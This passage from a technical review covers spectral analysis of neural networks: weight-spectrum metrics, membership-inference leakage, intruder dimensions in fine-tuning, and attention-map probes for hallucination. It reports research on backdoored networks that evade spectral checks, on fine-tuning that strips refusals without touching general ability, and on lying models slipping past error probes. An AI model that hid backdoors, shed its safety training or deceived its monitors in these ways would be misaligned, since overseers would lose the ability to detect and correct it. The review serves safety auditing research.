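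Computing it normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues avoid this with three assumptions. They treat training as regression with a squared error, they assume that the network fits its training data exactly, and they assume that the last layer does so with the smallest possible weights. The last-layer matrix W then contains enough information about the features to replace them in the formula. If WᵀW has m eigenvalues u₁ to u_m, the result is:

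F = (c/2) × (average of uᵢ) − ½ × (average of ln uᵢ) + ½ ln(2π/c)

The constant c sets how strongly the theory penalises large weights. Choosing the c that minimises F simplifies the formula to:

F = 1.42 + ½ ln(arithmetic mean of uᵢ / geometric mean of uᵢ)

Free energy then measures how uneven the spectrum is. Four eigenvalues of 4 have equal arithmetic and geometric means, which gives the minimum F, 1.42. Eigenvalues of 13, 1, 1 and 1 have the same arithmetic mean, but their geometric mean is 1.90, so F rises to 1.79. Unlike alpha, free energy also depends heavily on the smallest eigenvalues.

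The formula favours even spectra, which seems at odds with using it to justify heavy tails. Wilson and colleagues respond that a nearly random matrix would score best but could not fit a difficult training set. Among networks that do fit the data, the formula favours those whose spectrum stays closest to the Marchenko–Pastur law. They also fitted trained layers with a family of heavy-tailed curves and proved that, under further assumptions, free energy is lowest at an intermediate heaviness, so the theory does not support the rule that heavier is better. Image networks passed through this optimum during training and then began to overfit.

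On current image models, free energy had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy, while weighted alpha's correlation had the wrong sign. The −0.71 figure excludes vision transformers and networks that use dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) just before the last layer. Free energy did not predict accuracy in those two groups.

Wilson and colleagues compared six Pythia language models of 410 million to 12 billion weights and six Qwen3.5 models of 2 to 397 billion. The correlations with benchmark accuracy were −0.66 and −0.77. With six models, a random ordering would do at least as well about 9 and 5 per cent of the time, respectively. Ranking the models by size would probably predict their accuracy better. The theory also applies less well to these models, because they generally do not fit their training data exactly, and the version of the formula they require is not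 strictly comparable between models with representations of different lengths.

Free energy followed test error much more closely within a single training run, with correlations above 0.9 for both image and language models. For the image networks, however, this worked only when c came from the point in training with the lowest test error. Finding that point requires measuring test error, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

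### Predicting privacy leakage

A network that memorises its training data may reveal it. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data. The strongest attacks require training dozens of similar networks for comparison, which is a lot of computation for a routine check. Preen and Smith tested whether WeightWatcher's statistics could substitute for these attacks while using less computation.

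They trained 44 simple networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a dataset of numerical tables, and attacked each one using 64 comparison networks. Their best predictor was stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. It estimates how many directions a matrix effectively uses. Singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 52/49, or 1.06, while 4, 4, 4 and 2 give 52/16, or 3.25.

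The table shows rank correlations with the attack's AUC and with the share of training records it identified at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's performance on training data and on new data.

| Measure | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, Volkert | Records identified, CIFAR-10 | Records identified, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
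| Alpha | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

Stable rank predicted overall leakage better than the generalisation gap, the usual easily computed indicator. But the networks' layers ranged from 512 to 4,096 neurons wide, and larger matrices naturally have a higher stable rank. Preen and Smith suspect that stable rank mainly reflects capacity, in which case the number of weights in a network might have predicted leakage just as well.

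The results at a low false-alarm rate matter more for privacy, because an attacker who can confidently identify a few people does real harm. At that rate, stable rank did not help on CIFAR-10, and its relationship with leakage was reversed on Volkert. Alpha was more consistent: when Preen and Smith used it to pick out the networks that leaked most at that rate, its AUC was 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on Volkert. That is good enough for deciding which networks to attack first, but not for declaring a network safe to release.

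### Deleting the top of the spectrum

In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) removed large singular values to test whether a network uses them, which correlations cannot show. They deleted the strongest 1 per cent of directions from the query and key matrices in nine to twelve middle and late layers of four language models. For an attention head with 128 directions, that means two.

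In Llama-3.1-8B, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 25.1 points to 32.7. Scores fell by 24.1 points on reading questions that involve arithmetic and by 18.6 on science questions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 0.10. A random control lowered the GSM8K score by 2.6 points, so the particular directions mattered, not only the amount of change.

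The deletions also harmed abilities other than reasoning. Scores on coreference (working out what a word such as "she" refers to) dropped from 73.6 to 61.8, instruction-following from 71.4 to 67.9, and common-sense questions from 76.8 to 74.9. The models' attention to the relevant tokens fell, and they more often attached a value to the wrong person or object. This would harm any task in which a model has to keep several things apart, so the top directions seem to support many abilities rather than just one. Removing a dangerous skill this way would damage much else. None of the tests measured honesty or refusals.

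Shihab and colleagues also followed 12 small training runs on modular arithmetic. The spectrum of the weights became concentrated before accuracy jumped, with a median lead of 360 updates. As with the progress measures for grokking, this is easier to see afterwards, because they timed each change by when it reached a fraction of its final size, which nobody knows during training.

### Good training and good aims

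A safety auditor wants to predict what a model will do, including in untested conditions, and the spectrum of its weights alone is not enough for that. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts, but not what its directions mean. For example, if the last layer of a content filter has one row of weights for "harmful" and one for "harmless", swapping the rows reverses every verdict without changing the singular values or the metrics computed from them, including alpha, stable rank and free energy.

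A model with hidden aims may also be well trained. The backdoored image networks of Tran and colleagues classified ordinary pictures about as accurately as clean networks did, so even a perfect measure of accuracy would not have exposed them. The label-noise detector would probably miss such attacks too. A trigger with a consistent false label is a simple rule that a network can learn with few extra directions, whereas random labels require many. The number of poisoned images is also too small to detect, since 250 images are 0.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 and the detector's error on real labels was 3 per cent or more.

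Memorisation is the most safety-relevant property these measures address, because leaking personal data is itself harmful. To detect hidden behaviour, an analyst needs the directions in the weight matrices as well as their strengths, or labelled examples of bad models for comparison.

### Access, cost and scale

Alpha, stable rank and free energy require only the weights. The noise detector also needs several networks of the same design, trained with known amounts of label noise.

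These methods need little computation. WeightWatcher needs one decomposition per matrix, and free energy can be computed from the last layer alone. Loftus ran all the label-noise experiments on an Apple M1 computer, but Shihab and colleagues used about 200 hours on Nvidia A100 chips because they had to run the altered models on many benchmarks.

Free energy has been computed for models as large as Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights. The deletion experiments used models with up to 14 billion weights, and the more careful tests of label noise and privacy used networks with up to about 63 million.

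## Predicting what a model forgets from the new singular vectors that fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can destroy abilities unrelated to the new training data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions, and its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 93.0 to 1.1 per cent. Forgetting matters for safety because developers train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, and later fine-tuning may undo that training, even by accident.

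Researchers compare the singular vectors of the whole weight matrix before and after fine-tuning to see how it affects what the matrix already contained. Decomposing ΔW alone wouldn't show this, because ΔW leaves out the original weights.

### Strong directions with no counterpart in the original

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, introduced the term "intruder dimension" for a strong singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that resembles none of the original's. Their test works as follows:

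1. Take the SVD of the original matrix and of the fine-tuned one.
2. Select the k strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix, usually with k = 10.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of each with every output direction of the original, ignoring the sign.
4. Count a direction as an intruder if its highest similarity is below a cut-off, such as 0.5.

Suppose that fine-tuning adds 4 to every entry of a small matrix, which a LoRA adapter of rank 1 can do:

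```
| 5 0 0 0 0 |        | 9 4 4 4 4 |
| 0 4 0 0 0 |        | 4 8 4 4 4 |
| 0 0 3 0 0 |   →    | 4 4 7 4 4 |
| 0 0 0 2 0 |        | 4 4 4 6 4 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 |        | 4 4 4 4 5 |
```

The singular vectors of the original matrix are the five coordinate axes. The top singular value rises from 5 to 23.1, and its direction is now (0.49, 0.47, 0.44, 0.42, 0.40). These five numbers are its similarities with the axes, and all are below 0.5, so the direction is an intruder. The other four singular vectors each have a similarity of at least 0.68 with one of the axes.

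A 2 by 2 example would not work because a vector in n dimensions always has a similarity of at least 1/√n with one of n perpendicular directions. That minimum is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. An intruder in a square matrix like this one is therefore a mixture of many old directions, none of which dominates. *VeFA* (2025) objects that reordering the singular vectors can lower cosine similarities even when the model has forgotten nothing, and compares the spaces that the vectors span instead. The test above avoids the simplest form of this problem by checking each vector against all the originals.

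### Shrinking the intruders

Shuttleworth and colleagues studied RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, and versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on mathematics or code. The Llama models fine-tuned with LoRA had intruders among their ten strongest directions at ranks up to 256. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, even with cut-offs of 0.6 to 0.9.

Forgetting here means how much worse a model became at predicting text like its original training data. Among RoBERTa models fine-tuned with different learning rates, the number of intruders (the new singular vectors that fine-tuning adds) had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. For Llama 2, the correlation was 0.59. Neither model showed a significant correlation between the number of intruders and accuracy on the new task.

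To test for a causal link, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here σ is the intruder's singular value, and u and v are its output and input directions. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In the small example, λ = 0.7 would reduce the top singular value from 23.1 to 16.2. The table gives some of the results, as percentage changes from the fine-tuned model:

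| Model and new task | LoRA rank | λ | Forgetting | Accuracy on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | −33.2% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa, logical entailment | 1 | 0.3 | −14.5% | −8.3% |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −33.3% | −0.1% |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −46.5% | −15.0% |
| Llama 2, code | 16 | 0.5 | −24.4% | −0.6% |

Moderately shrinking the new singular vectors usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but shrinking them strongly could reduce it a lot at low ranks. Shrinking an original singular vector of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit of shrinking the new ones did not come simply from smaller weights.

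Intruders do not account for all forgetting. Shrinking one intruder in each matrix removed at most 52 per cent of the forgetting. Full fine-tuning also generally caused more forgetting than LoRA, although it produced no intruders. Counting intruders may help someone choose between two adapters for the same task, but a fully fine-tuned model may have forgotten more than either adapter despite having no intruders.

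When RoBERTa was fine-tuned on six tasks in a row, each LoRA adapter added its own intruder dimensions. The order then reversed, and the model forgot earlier tasks faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. This could be a particular problem for models that several developers fine-tune in turn.

### At what strength an intruder appears

In July 2026, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula that predicts when each layer will gain an intruder. It applies the idea behind the outlier threshold for random matrices to the measured spectrum of a trained layer. If s multiplies the whole adapter, with s = 1 as its normal strength, the first intruder should appear at:

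s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

BA is the product of the adapter's two matrices, σ₁(BA) is its largest singular value, and γ is a fixed scaling factor in LoRA. The critical strength θ̄ depends only on the original layer. If θ̄ is 6 and γσ₁(BA) is 4, s* is 1.5, and the layer should have no intruder at normal strength. If γσ₁(BA) is 12, s* is 0.5, and the layer should already have one.

To find θ̄, Xie and Alanwar assume that the update points in a random direction relative to the layer's singular vectors. An update of strength θ then creates a new singular value at the point z where D(z) = 1/θ², with:

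φ(z) = (1/p) Σᵢ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

D(z) = φ(z) × [cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

The layer has p singular values σᵢ, and c is its shorter side divided by its longer one. Above the largest singular value, D falls steadily towards zero, so a solution beyond a point z₀ exists only if θ is greater than θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀). D is infinite at the largest singular value, so the analyst has to choose a z₀ slightly above it. Moving z₀ from 0.01 to 3 per cent above the largest singular value typically changes θ̄ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in ordinary language models, so the prediction is approximate.

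Xie and Alanwar tested the law on 18 adapters for seven base models. Four were standard transformers (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2). The others were Mamba, which has no attention; OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks; and FLAN-T5, which has a separate encoder and decoder. They varied s for every adapted matrix and recorded the value at which the first intruder appeared. The law predicted this value to within a factor of two for 82 per cent of the matrices. At normal strength, it separated matrices with intruders from those without, with a mean AUC of 0.89 across the 14 adapters that had both kinds. It worked about as well on six adapters published by others on Hugging Face.

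Simpler predictions came close to the law on some measures. Predicting the adapter's median threshold for every matrix was accurate within a factor of two 83 per cent of the time, but finding that median requires the measurements that the law is meant to replace. Predictions that replaced θ̄ with the layer's largest singular value, as Shuttleworth and colleagues had suggested, were right 71 per cent of the time but ranked the matrices slightly better, with a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.66. Xie and Alanwar later combined two ways of choosing z₀, which raised the share of correct predictions to 98 per cent and the correlation to 0.83.

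The law also explains why full fine-tuning produces no intruders. On Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning spread its changes over about 385 directions, and the strongest reached only about 0.5 per cent of the critical strength.

### The rule that cut forgetting by 62 per cent

The AUC of 0.89 measures how well the law finds intruders, not how well it predicts forgetting. To link intruders to forgetting, Xie and Alanwar strengthened each of 16 adapters until the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 1.5 times the original model's. Across the adapters, that strength had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the adapter's median measured threshold.

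They then turned the law into a rule that limits each layer's update to 70 per cent of its critical strength. Mistral was the most fragile of the seven models. With an ordinary rank-256 adapter, 91 per cent of its adapted matrices had intruders, compared with none in OLMo 2. The table shows the rule's effect on Mistral, with ranges covering several versions of the rule. HellaSwag tests common sense.

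| Mistral-7B | Rise in perplexity | Mathematics (new task) | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 62.6% |
| Ordinary adapter | 4.71 | 64.6% | 53.4% |
| Adapter with limited strength | 1.77 | 66.0–68.4% | 57.8–58.5% |
| Adapter trained at half the learning rate | 1.12 | 68.8% | 59.0% |

The rule cut the rise in perplexity by 62 per cent, but halving the learning rate cut it by 76 per cent. Weakening the update by the same factor in every layer worked about as well as setting a separate limit for each. The improvement therefore came from a weaker update overall, and the layer-by-layer predictions added little.

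Researchers can use the law to tell which models need a weaker update. It indicated that Qwen was already safe, and halving Qwen's learning rate reduced a small rise in perplexity from 0.35 to 0.14 without improving accuracy. Using the law before training requires an estimate of how strong the finished adapter will be, which Xie and Alanwar took from an earlier run.

### Rival explanations of forgetting

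Abro and Tahir attribute the damage from full fine-tuning to the weak directions of ΔW. They treat the strong directions as the new skill and the rest as noise that nothing in training acted to remove. For a square matrix, they repair the model by deleting every singular value of ΔW below 2.858 times the median. If the values are 20, 8, 3, 2 and 1, the cut-off is 8.6 and only the 20 is kept.

Across 14 fine-tuned models, the repair recovered 81 per cent of the lost performance on average and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy on the new task. Averaging the old and new weights recovered 76 per cent and kept as much accuracy on the new task, but it lost more of the incidental improvements on other tests.

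This account and the one based on intruders can both be true because they concern different kinds of fine-tuning. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so the median singular value for a large matrix is zero and the repair would delete nothing.

Other researchers emphasise the rotation of the original singular vectors. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that restoring the original singular vectors affected performance much more than restoring the original singular values. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reduces forgetting by holding the strongest singular vectors in place during training.

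A predictor that doesn't use the spectrum may be more general. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that, whatever the training method, forgetting depends on how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities on the new task have moved from the original model's. Unlike counting intruders, measuring this shift requires running both models.

### Does a model forget its refusals in the same way?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether intruder dimensions are linked to the loss of refusals or any other safety behaviour. Shuttleworth et al. and Xie and Alanwar measured only general abilities and how well models predict ordinary text.

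Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training while leaving its general abilities intact, so a test for general forgetting can miss the loss. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 examples, 5 per cent of them unsafe. The share of harmful requests the model obeyed rose from 2.7 to 60.6 per cent, while its score on a science test went from 72.0 to 73.4 per cent.

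The effect of harmless data is less consistent. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets. Both models with 8 billion weights were about as safe afterwards as before, and only the smallest model became more harmful on average. Part of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these answers unsafe.

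Researchers also disagree about whether lost refusals are ordinary forgetting. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) treats them that way, but Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) argue in *RefusalGuard* that general forgetting does not adequately explain the loss. They found that fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples shifted the directions in a model's representations that produce refusals.

The closest evidence for a spectral link comes from Abro and Tahir, who tested whether their repair restored refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data:

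| Model | New task | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Pronoun puzzles | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Wikipedia questions | 97.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Medical questions | 95.0% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pronoun puzzles | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Wikipedia questions | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical questions | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% |

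In all four cases where fine-tuning reduced refusals, the repair recovered more than half the loss. In one of the other two cases, the repaired model refused less often than the original. The comparison omits simple weight averaging, which might have restored refusals just as well. The result also provides little evidence about intruders, because these models underwent full fine-tuning.

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) studied LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, including some trained to prefer harmful answers. Across 24 adapters, a score based on the SVD of the weight change ΔW had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of harmful requests the model complied with. Nearly all the scores were close to 0 for ordinary adapters and close to 1 for those trained to prefer harmful answers, so the correlation mainly reflects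 the gap between the two groups. Paul did not compare the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights with those of the original weights, which is necessary for counting intruders.

A test for intruders would probably also miss some lost refusals. When Xie and Alanwar built artificial updates along a layer's existing top directions, no intruder appeared at any strength. An adapter that suppressed refusals by weakening a direction the model already had could therefore pass the test.

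A direct experiment would shrink the intruder dimensions in adapters that make a model lose refusals, then check whether the refusals return. It would need a control that weakens the whole adapter by the same amount, because overall adapter strength explained most of the benefit on Mistral.

### Access, cost and scale

Counting intruders requires an SVD of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, but no data. The threshold law requires an SVD of only the original matrix, plus the adapter or an estimate of its strength. Measuring the actual thresholds takes minutes per matrix on one graphics card. Xie and Alanwar used about 300 GPU hours for their whole study, including training.

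They tested the law on standard transformers with up to 14 billion weights and on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has about 16 billion but uses only some of them for each token. Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank intruders in models with up to 7 billion weights, and Abro and Tahir tested refusal in models with up to 4 billion.

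## Flagging unreliable answers from the spectrum of attention maps

A language model produces new attention maps for each text it processes, so their spectrum can, in principle, show which answers to distrust. The spectrum of the model's weights cannot, because the weights are the same for every answer. Researchers have used the spectrum of attention maps to flag hallucinations without looking up facts or asking the model the same question several times.

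### The graph Laplacian of an attention map

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each with its own map. The entry a_ui is the share of token u's attention that goes to token i, so every row adds up to 1. In a model that generates text from left to right, a token cannot attend to later tokens, so all entries above the diagonal are zero. The map can be read as a graph with tokens as nodes and attention weights as links.

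The graph Laplacian is a matrix whose eigenvalues reflect how well connected a graph is. For a graph whose links have no direction, it is L = D − A, where A contains the link weights and D is a diagonal matrix of each node's total link weight. Two nodes joined by a link of weight w give the eigenvalues 0 and 2w, so the second eigenvalue shrinks towards zero as the link weakens. In a larger graph, a second-smallest eigenvalue near zero means that cutting a few weak links would split the graph in two.

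That is the kind of bottleneck that Binkowski and colleagues suspected behind hallucinations in 2025. Since attention has a direction, they changed the definition of D. For a text of T tokens, the entry for token i is the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens:

dᵢ = (a_ii + a_(i+1)i + … + a_Ti) / (T − i + 1)

L is then zero above the diagonal, like the attention map. The eigenvalues of such a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so nobody has to compute a decomposition:

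λᵢ = dᵢ − a_ii

Suppose a head produces this map for three tokens:

```
            to 1   to 2   to 3
from 1      1.0     0      0
from 2      0.8    0.2     0
from 3      0.6    0.3    0.1
```

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention received | 2.4/3 = 0.80 | 0.5/2 = 0.25 | 0.1/1 = 0.10 |
| Attention to itself | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Eigenvalue | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

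If token 3 gave 0.8 of its attention to token 2 and 0.1 to token 1, token 2's eigenvalue would rise to 0.30. A token's eigenvalue is positive only when later tokens attend to it more, on average, than it attends to itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue is never positive, and the last token's is always zero.

Each of these eigenvalues is the total attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself, so they no longer measure bottlenecks in the usual sense. For example, if token 3 gives 0.5 of its attention to token 1 and 0.3 to token 2, while token 4 gives 0.3 to token 1 and 0.5 to token 2, swapping these weights between tokens 3 and 4 changes which token attends to which but leaves every eigenvalue the same.

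### The LapEigvals probe

Binkowski and colleagues named their method LapEigvals. It works as follows:

1. Let the model answer a question, and record the attention map of every head in every layer, covering both question and answer.
2. Compute the Laplacian eigenvalues of each map and keep the k largest, with k between 5 and 100.
3. Join the values from all heads into one long list and compress it to 512 numbers with PCA.
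4. Train a logistic regression on labelled answers to predict whether an answer is a hallucination.

They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5 with six question-answering datasets of 817 to 10,000 questions each. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the answers with reference answers and labelled the wrong ones as hallucinations.

LapEigvals had the highest AUC in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, with scores from 0.69 to 0.89. The most informative baseline used the eigenvalues of the attention map itself, which are the tokens' attention to themselves. On trivia questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.843, compared with 0.889 for LapEigvals, so the attention that tokens receive from others adds useful information. An untrained score based on self-attention was close to guessing, at 0.49 to 0.59.

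Using all layers worked better than using the best single layer. Rewording the prompt made little difference, with AUCs between 0.882 and 0.895 across four versions.

### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention whatever the text is about. The most common one is the marker at the start of every text. Sinks may be useful to the model because a head that has no relevant information to add can attend to them instead of mixing in irrelevant information.

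The usual sink score is the average attention a token receives from itself and later tokens, which is almost exactly dᵢ. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that each LapEigvals eigenvalue is therefore a sink score minus the token's attention to itself. Their formula divides by one token fewer, which makes little difference in a long text. Their method, SinkProbe, omits the subtraction and trains the same kind of classifier on the largest sink scores.

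The table gives AUCs for Mistral-Nemo, the largest of the four models, with 12 billion parameters. The lookback ratio, an older measure, compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far.

| Dataset | Self-attention only | LapEigvals | Lookback ratio | SinkProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.815 | 0.860 | 0.866 | 0.878 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 0.730 | 0.765 | 0.782 | 0.787 |
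| SQuADv2 (reading questions) | 0.745 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.790 |
| HaluEvalQA (questions prone to hallucination) | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.779 | 0.806 | 0.804 | 0.821 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.811 |
| UMWP (mathematics problems) | 0.826 | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.876 |

SinkProbe beat LapEigvals in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, by about 0.02 on average. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between test splits, but because nearly all of them favor SinkProbe, the Laplacian seems unnecessary.

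The first token may explain part of the gain. In the three-token example, its sink score of 0.80 is by far the highest, but subtracting its attention to itself gives an eigenvalue of −0.20. LapEigvals keeps only the largest eigenvalues, so it will usually discard the strongest sink. In SinkProbe, the top-ranked sink is nearly always in the prompt and is probably the opening marker. Binkowski and colleagues found that this sink alone carries a strong signal, and that performance rose sharply when they added the next few sinks, which are more often in the answer.

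A version of the probe designed to use few scores kept 1 to 4 per cent of them, such as 38 out of 6,720 for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K. It tended to select sinks that also pass a large signal to the tokens attending to them. None of this proves that sinks cause hallucinations. The 2026 paper proposes testing that by changing how sinks form and checking whether the error rate falls.

### What symmetric features cannot show

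Many spectral tools require a symmetric matrix, in which the link from token 1 to token 2 is as strong as the link back. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, prove a limit on such tools. They first rescale the attention map, then split the result, M, into two parts:

M = ½(M + Mᵀ) + ½(M − Mᵀ)

Transposing M reverses every link, leaves the first, symmetric part unchanged, and flips the sign of the second. M and Mᵀ also have the same singular values. Any feature computed from the singular values of M, or from the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, is therefore the same for a map and its reverse.

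A detector that uses only the singular values of the attention matrix M and the eigenvalues of its symmetric part cannot tell which of two tokens attends to the other. If the second token attends only to the first and the first attends to nothing, M has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). If the first attends to the second instead, the rows are (0, 1) and (0, 0). Both matrices have singular values 1 and 0, and the symmetric part of both has eigenvalues ½ and −½.

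Losing the direction of attention matters for models such as BERT, whose tokens attend in both directions. It matters less for chatbots, because their tokens never attend to later ones, so the analyst already knows the direction and the reversed map can never occur. The symmetric part of a chatbot's attention map even determines the whole map, because doubling its entries below the diagonal restores the original values. The eigenvalues of the symmetric part alone still omit a lot of other information.

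Dahlem and colleagues list LapEigvals among the methods with this blind spot, but the method as originally defined does not have it. Reversing the three-token map changes the eigenvalues LapEigvals uses from −0.20, 0.05 and 0 to 0, 0.30 and 0.23. The theorem does apply to versions that first make the attention map symmetric.

They also measured each map's asymmetry, using the relative size of the second part of M. On its own, this measure scored between 0.53 and 0.63 in most tests. Adding it to symmetric features clearly improved the score in 5 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, with an average gain of 0.012. The measure captures the amount of asymmetry but not its direction, so a signed measure might do better.

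### Answer length as a shortcut

A detector can score well by picking up the length of an answer. Length alone gives an AUC of 0.96 on HaluEval, one of the datasets Dahlem and colleagues used, because its hallucinated answers are much longer than its correct ones. The AUC from length is 0.74 on MedHallu, a medical dataset, and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. The answers in these cases came with the datasets. The LapEigvals and SinkProbe tests used answers the models wrote themselves, where the link between length and hallucination may be weaker.

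Spectral features can unintentionally depend on text length. LapEigvals averages over the number of later tokens to prevent this, but a longer text still has more eigenvalues, and the maximum of a larger set tends to be higher.

Dahlem and colleagues corrected for length by comparing answers of similar length and removing any remaining length trend. This lowered AUCs by up to 0.28. Their own main features still had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.84, but the team used the labels to decide whether high or low values should count as suspicious. These AUCs therefore show that a signal exists, but they don't measure how accurate a finished detector would be.

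That choice matters because the direction of the relationship changed between datasets. One of their features, conductance, is low when the tokens fall into two groups with little attention between them, which is close to the original idea of a bottleneck. Hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance on HaluEval and, less clearly, high conductance on MedHallu. A threshold set on HaluEval would therefore flag the wrong answers on MedHallu. On TruthfulQA, all the methods performed close to chance, perhaps because the answers are short or because repeating a misconception does not disturb attention.

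### Moving a probe to another model or dataset

A LapEigvals probe cannot be reused directly on a new model, because the length of its input depends on the model's number of heads and layers. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, worked around this by reducing every model's attention maps to a common format. They trained LapEigvals and three probes of hidden activations on two model families and tested them on a third. The experiment covered eight Llama, Qwen and Ministral models and seven benchmarks, including coding and software tool use.

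| Method | Average AUC on an unseen model family |
|---|---|
| LapEigvals, adapted | 0.50 |
| Three probes of hidden activations | 0.51–0.52 |
| InterrogateLLM, no training | 0.72 |
| CHORD | 0.80 |

All four older probes did no better than chance. InterrogateLLM did far better without access to the model's internals. It has the model reconstruct the question from its answer, then checks the reconstruction against the original. CHORD, Deng and colleagues' own method, compares activations across layers and tokens and is trained specifically for transfer. It shows that different models share some internal signs of error, though it is not a spectral method.

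To adapt LapEigvals, Deng and colleagues made the attention maps symmetric, took the smallest eigenvalues instead of the largest, and averaged over the heads in each layer. If only a few heads carry the signal, as in SinkProbe, averaging would dilute it. The result is therefore not a clean test of the 2025 method, though the original could not have been transferred unchanged.

Changing the dataset hurt the probes less than changing the model did. When Deng and colleagues kept the same model, trained the four older probes on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh, the probes averaged between 0.64 and 0.68, which is better than guessing but worse than InterrogateLLM. In the 2025 tests, LapEigvals lost about as much performance across datasets as other attention-based probes, and all of them transferred poorly to TruthfulQA.

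### Errors and lies

All four studies label answers only as correct or incorrect, so their results concern error rather than deception. A model that knows the right answer and deliberately gives a wrong one would get the same label as a mistaken model, but the two might differ internally. If hallucinations occur when attention fails to reach the relevant information, a lying model may not show that failure, because it may need to find the right answer before giving a different one.

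For a direct test, researchers would instruct or train a model to give false answers to some of the questions it normally answers correctly, and match the true and false answers by length. The lie detectors that Goyal, Cen and Ho trained show that such data can be collected, but those detectors were not spectral. Until a probe passes such a test, a low hallucination score from it is not evidence that the model is answering honestly.

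### Access, cost and scale

These probes require the model's attention maps, so outsiders cannot use them on closed models. They also need labelled answers from the same model, usually hundreds or thousands.

The eigenvalues take almost no computation, and one Nvidia A40 chip was enough to collect the maps for the 2025 experiments. Storing the maps is harder, because the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B produce about a billion entries for a text of 1,000 tokens. Efficient attention software avoids storing full maps, so routine monitoring would need special code that keeps only the column totals and the diagonal.

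LapEigvals and SinkProbe have worked as designed on models with up to 12 billion weights. Deng and colleagues ran their adapted version on models with up to 70 billion weights, where it did no better than chance after training on other model families.
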